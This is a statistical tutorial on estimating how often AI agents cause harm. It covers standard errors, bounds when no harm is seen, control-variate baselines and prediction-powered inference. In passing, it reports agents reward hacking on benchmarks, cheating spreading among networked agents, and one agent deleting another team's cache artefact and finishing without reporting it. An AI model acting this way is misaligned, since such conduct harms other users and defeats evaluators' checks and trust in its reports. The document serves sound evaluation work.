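# Control variates for estimating AI agent failure rates: when a learned baseline reduces variance and when it causes bias

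## Measuring how often an agent causes harm

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Agents sometimes cause harm along the way, for example by deleting someone else's files or tampering with the test meant to check their work. To estimate how often this happens, an evaluator gives the agent many tasks and reports the share of runs in which it did harm. This estimate is rough when harm is rare. A control variate is a statistical tool for making the estimate more precise without running the agent more often. It cancels part of the chance variation using a prediction whose average the evaluator already knows. How much it can help depends on where the chance variation comes from.

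### Runs and the harm indicator

A run, or rollout, is one episode of an agent acting on a task, from the first prompt to the final state. A record of a run typically holds the environment's set-up, what the agent saw, its messages and tool calls, the state of the environment after each step, the timing and how the episode ended (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, *Rollout Cards*, 2026). The harm indicator reduces the record to a single number, 1 if the agent did the harmful thing and 0 if it did not.

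For example, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark for reward hacking, which means cheating by satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The indicator is 1 when the agent cheated, and the published figure is the share of such runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report, gives rates of 50.9% and 62.8% for the two worst models. It adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one case, an agent assigned to free space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte artefact that another team was still using,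 then finished without filing a report.

Someone has to decide whether a run counts as a 1. Evaluators typically have people read the transcripts or use a second language model as a judge. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both can be unreliable, and proposes planting detectable hacks in the tasks so that software can recognise cheating automatically. NIST, the US standards institute, had people confirm every case of successful cheating that it reported from a set of older agent evaluations. This guards against false alarms but not misses, so NIST presents its figures as detections by its review tool, not as a statement about how any model behaves.

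The harm rate, or failure rate, is the expected value of the harm indicator over a stated set of tasks and under stated conditions. The share of harmful runs approaches this rate as the evaluator runs the agent more times. The conditions can matter as much as the model, so the same model can have different harm rates. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When agents faced a new problem and an empty record of teammates' work, 32% cheated if the record they had seen earlier was also empty, and 70% cheated if they had earlier seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

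### Bias, variance and standard error

If an evaluator repeated an evaluation many times, with fresh runs each time, the reported harm rates would vary. Bias is the difference between the average of those reported rates and the true harm rate. Variance is the average squared distance of the reported rates from their own average. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it can be expressed in percentage points, like the harm rate itself. More runs reduce the standard error but generally don't correct bias caused by how the evaluator collects or scores them.

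Take 2,000 runs on 2,000 different tasks, by an agent whose true harm rate $p$ is 1%. The evaluator should expect 20 harmful runs. Because the harm indicator $Y$ is always 0 or 1, $Y^2$ equals $Y$, so the variance of a single run is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent runs divides the variance by $n$:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{2000}} \approx 0.0022$$

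The standard error is about 0.22 percentage points on a rate of 1%. That is 20 harmful runs, give or take 4.5, and about 95% of repeated evaluations would produce between 11 and 29. Two careful teams could test the same agent and report 0.6% and 1.4% without either making a mistake.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it to 0.11 points takes four times as many runs, 8,000 instead of 2,000. Comparing two safe agents is harder still. If the true rates of two models were 0.8% and 1.1%, the figures Gray Swan reports for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, 2,000 independent runs of each would give a difference of 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.31. The evaluator would need about 8,400 runs of each model to make the difference twice its standard error. Real evaluations tend to be much smaller. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% around the 4.1%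 that Gray Swan measured for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If that is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce.

The formula above assumes independence. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, so one early cheat could set off many more. Such a network provides far less information about the harm rate than 256 agents working separately, so the formula would overstate the estimate's precision.

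Bias is harder to notice, and it often comes from how runs are counted, including those that crash. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), a paper on coding agents, scores a crashed run as 0 and keeps it in the average. This is cautious for a success score, but for a harm indicator, where 0 means no harm, it counts every crash as good behaviour. If 200 of the 2,000 runs crash and 20 of the rest are harmful, the harm rate is 1.0% with the crashes counted as harmless and 1.1% with them left out. Both figures are wrong if the agent tends to crash on the tasks where it would have done harm. Masters and colleagues audited 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents and found none that reports the number of failed or skipped runs next to the headline score. When they re-scored stored outputs under different reporting rules, some scores moved by as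 much as 20.9 percentage points, a difference that more runs would not have removed.

Limiting how long the agent may work can have a similar effect. Results published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in March 2026 suggest that evaluations with modest compute limits understate what models can do on cybersecurity tasks. Those results concern capability, but such limits could also hide harm, because an agent that the evaluator stops early may never reach the step at which it would have done damage.

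### When no run is harmful

With a very safe agent the evaluator may see no harm at all. Putting an observed rate of zero into the standard-error formula gives a standard error of zero, which is absurd. A better approach is to ask how large the true rate could be before a clean record became surprising. If the harm rate is $p$, the probability of $n$ harmless runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the upper 95% bound:

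$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent causes no harm in 2,000 runs, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its harm rate is below about 0.15%, but the rate could still be one in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a developer needs 30,000 runs without harm.

### Two targets

A harm rate needs a stated set of tasks, which can be either a fixed benchmark or a wider population of tasks that the benchmark samples. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the agent does harm on one run of task $t$. The first target is the average of $p_t$ over the benchmark, and the second is the average over the population. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines a success rate of the second kind for coding agents, as the expected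 probability of solving a task drawn from a distribution of tasks. The same definition works with harm in place of success.

The estimate can be the same in both cases: the average of the indicator over all tasks and runs. Its standard error differs because only the second target requires accounting for chance in which tasks ended up on the benchmark. Gray Swan's figure is an average over 25 scenarios that its researchers wrote. Using it to describe those scenarios requires no further assumption about the tasks. Using it as the rate at which the agent would cheat in ordinary office work requires assuming that the scenarios resemble a random sample of such work.

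The rule for zero harms can give very different upper bounds depending on the target. Suppose an agent goes through 25 scenarios five times each and never cheats. For the average over those scenarios, the bound is 3/125, or 2.4%. If the evaluator drew the scenarios at random from a wider population, the bound for that population must allow for the worst case, in which each scenario either always or never triggers cheating. Repeats then add no information, so the bound is 3/25, or 12%.

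### Variation between tasks and within a task

The law of total variance separates the two kinds of luck. For a run on a randomly drawn task, with $p$ now the average of $p_t$ over the population,

$$\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p_t(1-p_t)]}_{\text{within-task}} \;+\; \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_t)}_{\text{between-task}}$$

The within-task part is the chance variation among runs of one task, averaged over tasks. The between-task part comes from differences between tasks. For a 0-or-1 outcome, the first part equals $p - \mathbb{E}[p_t^2]$ and the second equals $\mathbb{E}[p_t^2] - p^2$, so they sum to the total variance, $p - p^2$.

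An overall harm rate of 1% is compatible with very different splits:

| How the harm is spread over tasks | Within-task | Between-task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task carries a 1% chance | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| 2% of tasks carry a 50% chance, the rest none | 0.0050 | 0.0049 | 0.0099 |
| 1% of tasks always lead to harm, the rest never | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

With one run on each of 2,000 randomly drawn tasks, the standard error for the population is 0.22 points in all three rows. The split between within-task and between-task variance matters when the evaluator reuses tasks. In the middle row, if the evaluator instead runs 200 tasks ten times each, the within-task part is still averaged over 2,000 runs, but the between-task part is averaged over only 200 tasks. The variance is then $0.0049/200 + 0.0050/2000$, and the standard error rises to 0.52 points. For the fixed-benchmark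 target, the first term disappears, and the standard error is 0.16 points if the 200 tasks have the same mix as the population.

*Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) measures within-task variation by resampling 2,700 recorded episodes of a robot-controlling agent, 50 for each of 54 task variants. The paper draws six episodes per variant, computes the overall score, and repeats this 10,000 times. The scores averaged 34.59, and the central 95% ranged from 30.65 to 38.51. Every draw covered the same 54 variants, so none of this nearly eight-point spread comes from the choice of tasks, and a claim about robot tasks in general would need a wider range.

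An evaluator needs to run each task more than once to tell the two parts apart, because a single 0 or 1 gives almost no information about $p_t$. Li and colleagues run each task three times. They compute the share of successes $\hat p_t$ on each task, average $\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)$ over tasks, and multiply by $r/(r-1)$, where $r$ is the number of runs per task. Without the multiplier, an estimate from a few runs would understate the variation on average.

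### What the runs cost

This matters mainly because runs cost money. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the price of one pass over several agent benchmarks as of June 2026. The 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost between 715 and 935 US dollars, depending on the model. The 165 tasks of GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, cost between 122 and 1,305 dollars. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents across benchmarks, spent about 40,000 dollars on 21,730 runs, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, cites one expensive test on which each attempt by GPT-6 Astra cost 27.10 dollars on average.

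These are mostly benchmarks of ability, not of harm, but a harm evaluation with runs of similar length should cost about as much. Applied to the shared example, the prices come to the following, in rounded US dollars:

| Price taken from | Per run | 2,000 runs | 8,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, cheapest model | 1.43 | 2,900 | 11,400 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, average | 1.84 | 3,700 | 14,700 |
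| GAIA, most expensive model | 7.91 | 15,800 | 63,300 |
| Embodied First Exam, GPT-6 Astra | 27.10 | 54,200 | 216,800 |

The extra testing between the third and fourth columns halves the standard error for one agent in one configuration. Developers re-test after every change to the prompt, the tools or the model, as Shi and colleagues point out, so they repeat that extra testing dozens of times in a development cycle.

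A baseline, which is a predicted outcome for each run, can reduce the number of runs needed for a precise estimate. The evaluator subtracts the prediction from the actual outcome, so only the unpredicted part still varies. The evaluator then adds back the baseline's average so that the result still estimates the same harm rate.

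## What a baseline fixed in advance can do

Suppose that, in the earlier example of 2,000 runs on 2,000 different tasks, the evaluator also has a classifier that flags tasks whose descriptions look risky. It was trained on the runs of an earlier agent. The classifier flags 3% of all tasks. Harm occurs in 25% of runs on flagged tasks and 0.258% of runs on the others, for an overall rate of 1%. On average, 60 of the 2,000 tasks are flagged and produce 15 harmful runs, while the other 1,940 produce 5.

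The number of flagged tasks in the sample varies by chance. An evaluator who draws 70 of them will probably see too many harmful runs, and can know this before looking at any outcomes. A control variate uses that knowledge to correct the estimate.

### The estimator

Let $Y_i$ be the harm indicator of run $i$ and $B_i$ its baseline, in this case 1 if the task carries a flag and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\mu_B$ be the baseline mean, the average of the baseline over the whole distribution of tasks, in this case 0.03. The coefficient $c$ sets how strongly to correct. The estimate of the harm rate is then

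$$\hat p_c \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - c\,B_i\right) + c\,\mu_B \;=\; \bar Y - c\left(\bar B - \mu_B\right)$$

where the bars denote averages over the $n$ runs. The right-hand form is the easier one to read: start from the plain average and adjust it by how far the sample's baseline strayed from its known mean.

Suppose the evaluator draws 70 flagged tasks and sees 23 harmful runs. The plain estimate is 1.15%. The flagged share is 3.5% instead of 3%, so with a coefficient of 0.247 (derived below), the correction lowers the estimate by 0.247 × 0.5, or 0.12 percentage points, to 1.03%. The correction can also make an estimate worse. With 70 flagged tasks and only 18 harmful runs, it would move the estimate from 0.90% to 0.78%, further from the truth. Lower variance means only that the correction helps on average over many evaluations.

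### Why a bad baseline causes no bias

The expected value of the estimate takes one line to work out. Since the tasks in the runs come from the distribution that defines $\mu_B$, the expected value of each $B_i$ is $\mu_B$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p_c] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[Y] - c\,\mathbb{E}[B] + c\,\mu_B \;=\; p - c\,\mu_B + c\,\mu_B \;=\; p$$

This argument holds whether or not the baseline predicts harm. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the same argument for machine predictions of any kind in *No Free Lunch*. In *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, Lee and Kim (2026) also conclude, for a much wider class of estimates, that a wrong prediction rule only reduces precision.

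An evaluator could even toss a coin for each task, subtract 1 from the task's result for heads and nothing for tails, and add back 0.5. The estimate would still be right on average, but it would be close to useless because the standard error would rise from 0.22 to 1.14 percentage points and about one evaluation in five would produce a negative harm rate.

The proof requires the evaluator to fix the baseline and the coefficient before seeing the outcomes. If the baseline is a classifier trained on the same 2,000 runs, the expected value of $B_i$ may no longer equal $\mu_B$. The proof also requires $\mu_B$ to describe the tasks the agent actually ran. If the evaluator instead takes the baseline mean from another collection, in which 4% of tasks carry a flag, every estimate is too high by 0.247 × 1, or about 0.25 points. When the true rate is 1%, this error is larger than the chance variation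 the evaluator set out to reduce.

### How much the variance falls

Write $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ for the variances of the outcome and the baseline. The variance of one corrected outcome is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y - cB) \;=\; \sigma_Y^2 - 2c\operatorname{Cov}(Y,B) + c^2\sigma_B^2$$

The middle term is the gain, and it grows in proportion to $c$. The last term is noise that the baseline itself brings in, and it grows with the square of $c$. Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives the best coefficient, and putting that back into the formula gives the variance ratio, the variance of the corrected estimate divided by that of the plain average:

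$$c^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,B)}{\sigma_B^2}, \qquad \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_{c^*})}{\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y)} = 1 - \rho^2$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between outcome and baseline. Any coefficient between 0 and $2c^*$ beats the plain average, and anything outside that range does harm.

*A Perspective on the Use of Control Variables to Increase the Efficiency* (Lavenberg and Welch, 1981) already surveyed the theory behind these formulas and its uses in simulation. *Variance Reduction Techniques*, a chapter of Glasserman's textbook on Monte Carlo methods, uses the factor $1-\rho^2$ to show how much a control variate shortens a simulation. A correlation of 0.95 makes the simulation ten times faster, 0.90 five times, and 0.70 about twice. The benefit drops quickly as the correlation falls, and Glasserman advises that a control variate needs a rather high correlation to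 be worth much.

For a yes-or-no flag, the best coefficient is simply the difference between the two harm rates, 0.25 − 0.00258, or 0.247. The covariance of flag and harm is 0.0075 − 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0072, and the flag's own variance is 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291. So

$$\rho^2 = \frac{0.0072^2}{0.0291 \times 0.0099} \approx 0.18$$

The correlation is 0.42 and the variance falls by 18%, which lowers the standard error from 0.22 to 0.20 percentage points. With the flag, 1,640 runs give the same precision as 2,000 without it. Saving 360 runs saves about 660 dollars at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of 1.84 dollars per run, and nearly 9,800 dollars at the 27.10 dollars per attempt of the most expensive test priced earlier.

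The evaluator can take a value for $c^*$ from earlier evaluations. A rough value is good enough, since the variance changes slowly near its minimum. Estimating $c^*$ from the current runs instead has its own drawback.

### Where the baseline mean comes from

So far the evaluator has known $\mu_B$ exactly. When the baseline is a classifier that reads only task descriptions, the evaluator usually estimates $\mu_B$ by averaging the baseline over a pool, a large set of further tasks from the same source on which the evaluator never runs the agent.

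The result is an estimator that statisticians and machine-learning researchers know as prediction-powered inference (PPI). Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it for scientists who have a small set of trusted measurements and a much larger set of cases where they have only a model's predictions. For an average, their estimate is

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j)}_{\text{average prediction in the pool}} + \;\;\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f(X_i)\right)}_{\text{average prediction error in the runs}}$$

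This is the control-variate estimate with $f(X_i)$ as the baseline, $c = 1$, and the pool average in place of $\mu_B$. A later version, PPI++, allows other values of $c$. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, write PPI++ as the plain average plus a term whose mean is zero, which is the definition of a control variate. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) calls PPI's variance reduction a direct instance of the control-variate principle. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that PPI for an average is identical to an estimator that Cassel and colleagues published in 1976 for surveys in which some facts about every member of the population are already known. The original PPI paper draws its examples from fields such as proteomics, astronomy and ecology, but the algebra also applies to agents because it needs only an outcome and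 a prediction.

A pool average is itself an estimate, so it adds variance. If the pool has $N$ tasks drawn independently of the runs,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_c) \;=\; \frac{\sigma_Y^2 - 2c\operatorname{Cov}(Y,B) + c^2\sigma_B^2}{n} \;+\; \frac{c^2\sigma_B^2}{N}$$

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that with $n$ runs and a pool of $N$ tasks, the best coefficient and the variance reduction are both multiplied by $N/(n+N)$, so the variance ratio is $1 - \rho^2 N/(n+N)$. With a pool of 20,000 tasks and 2,000 runs, the factor is 0.91, the coefficient falls from 0.247 to 0.225, and the flag removes about 16% of the variance instead of 18%. With a pool of 2,000, it would remove only 9%. If the pool includes the 2,000 test tasks, only the remaining tasks add information, so a pool of 20,000 counts as 18,000.

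Even a pool of 20,000 tasks would be large for an agent benchmark, at 40 times the size of SWE-bench Verified. An evaluator could generate that many tasks automatically at low cost, but having experts write each scenario by hand would be expensive.

A pool can also consist of finished runs that nobody has checked. The baseline is then a cheap language-model judge's verdict, and the true outcome is a careful human reviewer's verdict. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that PPI is unbiased in this setting at every sample size and gives its exact variance for yes-or-no outcomes. Such a baseline can be far more accurate than one based only on the task, because the judge reads what the agent did. But the evaluator has to pay for every run in the pool, so the method saves money only on human review.

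In some cases the evaluator can sample the baseline repeatedly instead of using a pool. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, uses signals that language models generate for each question. The evaluator can estimate the average of these signals as precisely as needed by paying to generate more of them. The paper is about estimating accuracy rather than harm, but the same approach would suit a baseline from a much cheaper model than the agent under test.

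### Good ranking, small gain

An 18% reduction may seem low for a flag that catches three-quarters of the harm. People who build classifiers usually judge them by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful run has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

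In the example, 75% of harmful runs are on flagged tasks, compared with 2.3% of harmless runs. A harmful run therefore scores higher than a harmless one with probability 0.75 × 0.977, or 0.733, and the two tie with probability 0.261. The AUROC is 0.733 plus half of 0.261, or about 0.86, which is good for a classifier by most standards.

The variance in the number of harmful runs explains why this helps so little. The total is 2,000 × 0.0099, or 19.8, and it comes from three places:

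| Source of chance | Variance in the number of harmful runs |
|---|---|
| How many flagged tasks the evaluator draws | 3.6 |
| Which of the flagged tasks lead to harm | 11.2 |
| Which of the other tasks lead to harm | 5.0 |

The correction removes the variance in the top row, which is 18% of the total, and cannot reduce the rest. Most of the variance comes from whether a risky task actually goes wrong when it is run. The flag narrows the possible harm down to 60 tasks, but each of them still has a one in four chance of causing harm.

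A confident score can be worse than no score. Suppose the classifier outputs 0.9 on flagged tasks and 0 elsewhere, and the evaluator takes these as probabilities and subtracts them with coefficient one, as the original form of PPI does. The variance of a corrected outcome is

$$0.0099 - 2(0.9)(0.0072) + 0.9^2(0.0291) \;\approx\; 0.0205$$

which is about twice the variance of the plain average. The AUROC is still 0.86, because the ranking hasn't changed. The trouble is that 45 of the 60 flagged tasks turn out harmless, and each of them now contributes an error of 0.9. Song and colleagues give the general condition: with coefficient one, a baseline helps only if its variance is less than twice its covariance with the outcome. For this flag, that means a score below about 0.49 on flagged tasks.

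For the overconfident score, the best coefficient is 0.247/0.9, or about 0.275, which scales every 0.9 down to 0.247 and restores the 18%. If the classifier had output the true rates, 0.25 and 0.00258, the best coefficient would have been one. No other way of using the same flag would do better than the best coefficient, at least in large samples. Chen and colleagues note that when the outcome and the prediction are both yes-or-no, the estimate with that coefficient reaches the theoretical limit on precision.

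### Rare harms

The AUROC compares harmful runs with harmless ones and takes no account of how many there are of each. The variance reduction depends heavily on it. Chen and colleagues give formulas for a yes-or-no flag in terms of the harm rate and the shares of harmful and harmless runs that the flag marks. Holding those shares at 75% and 2.3% and changing only the harm rate gives the following:

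| Harm rate | AUROC | Flagged tasks that lead to harm | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.86 | 79% | 55% |
| 1% | 0.86 | 25% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 0.86 | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.86 | 0.33% | 0.24% |

The same classifier that halves the variance for a common harm barely reduces it for a rare one, because false alarms make up more of its flags as the harm gets rarer. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (Huang, Wang and Zhu, 2025) finds a similar effect in tests of whether two quantities are related. Correlations shrink towards zero as the event becomes rarer, even as the sample grows, and the test's power depends on the number of events, not the total number of observations.

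This is unfortunate because rare harms take the most labelled runs to measure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the number of labelled runs needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate. An evaluator who wants to see 20 harmful runs at a rate of 0.1% needs 20,000 runs, and the flag would save about 460 of them.

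A better classifier would help, but only up to a ceiling. A baseline that reads only the task can at best output $p_t$, the task's true probability of harm, and Lee and Kim prove that no estimator of this kind can beat a predictor that equals the true conditional average. With one run per task, such a baseline removes exactly the between-task part of the variance. If no task has a harm probability above some maximum $m$, then $\mathbb{E}[p_t^2]$ is at most $m\,p$, and

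$$\text{share of variance removed} \;\le\; \frac{m\,p - p^2}{p(1-p)} \;=\; \frac{m-p}{1-p} \;<\; m$$

So the share of the variance that a task-level baseline removes is always smaller than the harm probability of the riskiest task. If the agent does harm one time in four on the riskiest tasks and 1% of the time overall, no classifier can remove more than 24% of the variance. The flag already removes 18%, which is most of that. To halve the variance, an evaluator needs tasks on which the agent does harm more than half the time and a classifier that can identify them.

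The correction helps even less when no run is harmful, which is the typical result of 2,000 runs per model in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. The plain estimate is then zero, and the corrected estimate is $-c(\bar B - \mu_B)$, which reflects how many flagged tasks the evaluator happened to draw. With 70 flagged tasks, the corrected estimate would be −0.12%. The upper bound of about $3/n$ is more useful here.

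### Fixed benchmarks and sampled tasks

All the gains so far come from luck in the draw of tasks. On a fixed benchmark there is no draw. Suppose a benchmark has $T$ tasks, the evaluator runs each of them $r$ times, and task $t$ has baseline $b_t$. The average baseline over all the runs is

$$\bar B \;=\; \frac{1}{Tr}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\,b_t \;=\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} b_t \;=\; \mu_B$$

The correction is zero in every evaluation, so an evaluator who runs 25 scenarios five times each and reports the average over those scenarios gains nothing even from a model that predicts perfectly which scenarios are dangerous. The ALE paper estimates the failure rate at a given prompt, so a baseline that depends only on the prompt is a constant and doesn't help there either.

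When an evaluator runs every benchmark task equally often, a baseline has no uneven task mix left to correct. Statisticians call this stratification, which means fixing the mix of cases in advance instead of correcting for it afterwards. Glynn and Szechtman set out formal connections between stratification and control variates in *Some New Perspectives on the Method of Control Variates*. If the evaluator instead picked a task at random for each run, a baseline could recover some of the precision lost to the uneven mix, but running every task equally often recovers all of it without a classifier.

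A baseline becomes useful again when the evaluator can run only part of the benchmark. Suppose the benchmark has 10,000 tasks and the evaluator runs 2,000 of them, drawn at random, once each. The classifier can score all 10,000, so the baseline mean is exact and the pool term disappears, as Mozer explains for surveys of a finite population. If the chance of harm depends only on whether a task is flagged, the flag removes about 15% of the variance. This is a little less than 18% because running a fifth of the benchmark already removes some of the variance that comes from sampling tasks.

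The largest gains come when the target is a wider population and the evaluator runs a few tasks many times. Take 200 randomly drawn tasks with ten runs each, again with equal harm rates inside each group. The between-task variance is 0.0018 and the within-task variance 0.0081, so the plain average has a variance of

$$\frac{0.0018}{200} + \frac{0.0081}{2000} \;\approx\; 0.000013$$

and a standard error of 0.36 points. With a known baseline mean, the flag removes the first term and brings the standard error down to 0.20. That is a 69% cut in variance from the same flag that managed 18% before, and it makes 200 tasks as informative as 2,000. Real tasks will differ in risk inside each group, so some of the first term would remain. Still, an evaluator with a small set of expensive environments has more to gain from a task-level baseline than one with thousands of cheap tasks, as long as there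 is some way to learn the baseline mean for the wider population.

A baseline that depends only on the task cannot cancel within-task luck, because its value is the same on every repeat. A baseline that depends on events during the run can vary between repeats, so it can cancel part of this luck if the evaluator can work out the baseline's mean.

### Baselines in reinforcement learning

Many machine-learning engineers know baselines from training, where they follow different rules. In policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely. For an action $a$ with reward $R$, the estimated direction of improvement is

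$$(R - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(a)$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the model takes the action, and $\nabla \log \pi(a)$ is the change in the parameters that would raise that probability fastest. The baseline $b$ must not depend on the action. Nobody adds anything back, because the baseline multiplies a term whose average is already zero. The probabilities of all actions always sum to 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(a)\right] \;=\; \sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(a)}{\pi(a)} \;=\; \nabla \sum_a \pi(a) \;=\; \nabla 1 \;=\; 0$$

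Even a constant baseline can greatly reduce variance. Suppose two equally likely actions have rewards of 101 and 99, and $\nabla \log \pi$ is +0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second. Without a baseline, the estimates are 50.5 and −49.5. Their average, 0.5, is correct, but each estimate is off by 50. Subtracting 100 from both rewards leaves 1 and −1, so both estimates become exactly 0.5 and the variance is zero.

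Subtracting a constant baseline doesn't reduce variance when an evaluator is measuring the average reward. If the rewards are 101 and 99, subtracting 100 from each and adding it back returns 101 and 99, so the variance is unchanged. In evaluation, a baseline helps only through its variation from run to run. A model that predicts a 1% chance of harm on every task may be perfectly calibrated and still leave the estimate unchanged.

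In *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, Paxton (2026) aptly describes the learned baselines used in training language models as control-variate methods "in spirit". Schmid, Burch and colleagues (2018) use a form much closer to the evaluator's in *Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, which is about a method for learning to play games such as poker. Their baseline depends on the action, so its average is not zero. They therefore subtract its sampled value and add back its expected value. They also warn that a baseline with too little covariance can raise the variance.

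An evaluator who follows the training habit of subtracting the baseline without adding back its mean will seriously underestimate the harm rate. Subtracting 0.247 for each flagged task gives, on average, an estimate of 1% minus 0.74%, or 0.26%. This is the harm rate on unflagged tasks alone, and it makes the agent look almost four times safer than it is.

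## Correcting for chance at each step of a run

A baseline that depends only on the task does not correct for chance differences between runs of the same task. A prediction updated at each step of the run can correct for some of them, if the evaluator knows how likely the agent was to make each choice.

### A single choice

Suppose that at one point in every run, the agent either asks a person for permission or goes ahead alone. It asks with probability 0.95, and harm follows in 0.2% of those runs. It goes ahead alone with probability 0.05, and harm follows in 16.2% of those runs. The overall harm rate is 0.95 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.162, or 1%, as in the earlier example. For simplicity, suppose these figures are the same for all 2,000 tasks. There is then no between-task variance, so a task-level baseline could not help.

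The evaluator expects the agent to act alone in 100 of the 2,000 runs. If it does so in 115, the plain estimate will probably be too high. To correct each run, the evaluator takes the predicted harm before the choice, 0.01, and subtracts the predicted harm after the choice the agent made. The difference is 0.008 for asking and −0.152 for acting alone, and the evaluator adds it to the recorded outcome:

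| What happens in the run | Probability | Plain outcome | Corrected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, no harm | 94.81% | 0 | 0.008 |
| Asks, harm | 0.19% | 1 | 1.008 |
| Acts alone, no harm | 4.19% | 0 | −0.152 |
| Acts alone, harm | 0.81% | 1 | 0.848 |

Weighted by their probabilities, the corrected outcomes still average 0.01. Their variance is 0.0087 instead of 0.0099. The part that disappears is the variance of the predicted harm:

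$$0.95\,(0.008)^2 + 0.05\,(0.152)^2 \approx 0.0012$$

The correction removes 12% of the total variance. The standard error falls from 0.22 to 0.21 percentage points, and about 1,750 corrected runs are as informative as 2,000 uncorrected ones. The corrected outcomes are no longer 0 or 1, so the evaluator must compute the standard error from their actual spread instead of from $p(1-p)$.

The earlier control-variate formula gives the same correction. The baseline is a flag for whether the agent acts alone, the coefficient is 0.162 − 0.002, or 0.16, and the baseline mean is 0.05. With 115 runs in which the agent acts alone, the correction lowers the estimate by 0.16 × 0.75, or 0.12 points. But the evaluator can now calculate the baseline mean from the agent's own probabilities, without a pool.

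### The general correction

Real runs contain many choices. Let $s_0$ be the state at the start of the run, $s_1$ the state after the first step, and so on up to the final state $s_T$. A value function $V$ gives each state a predicted probability that the run will count as harmful. At the end nothing remains to predict, so $V(s_T) = Y$. If $\pi(a \mid s_t)$ is the probability of next step $a$, the average predicted value over the possible next steps is

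$$\bar V(s_t) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\, V(s_t, a)$$

where $(s_t, a)$ is the state that step $a$ leads to. At every step, the evaluator adds this average and subtracts the value of the state the run actually reached:

$$Y^* = Y + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[\,\bar V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})\,\right]$$

To see that this causes no bias, take one step and hold everything before it fixed. Then $\bar V(s_t)$ is a constant, and only the next state is random:

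$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\bar V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t\,\right] = \bar V(s_t) - \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\,V(s_t,a) = 0$$

The correction at each step averages zero from every state the run can reach, so the sum of all the corrections also averages zero. The proof works for any function $V$, as long as both terms use the same one. Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006) give the full argument in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, padding shorter runs with empty steps so that all runs have the same length.

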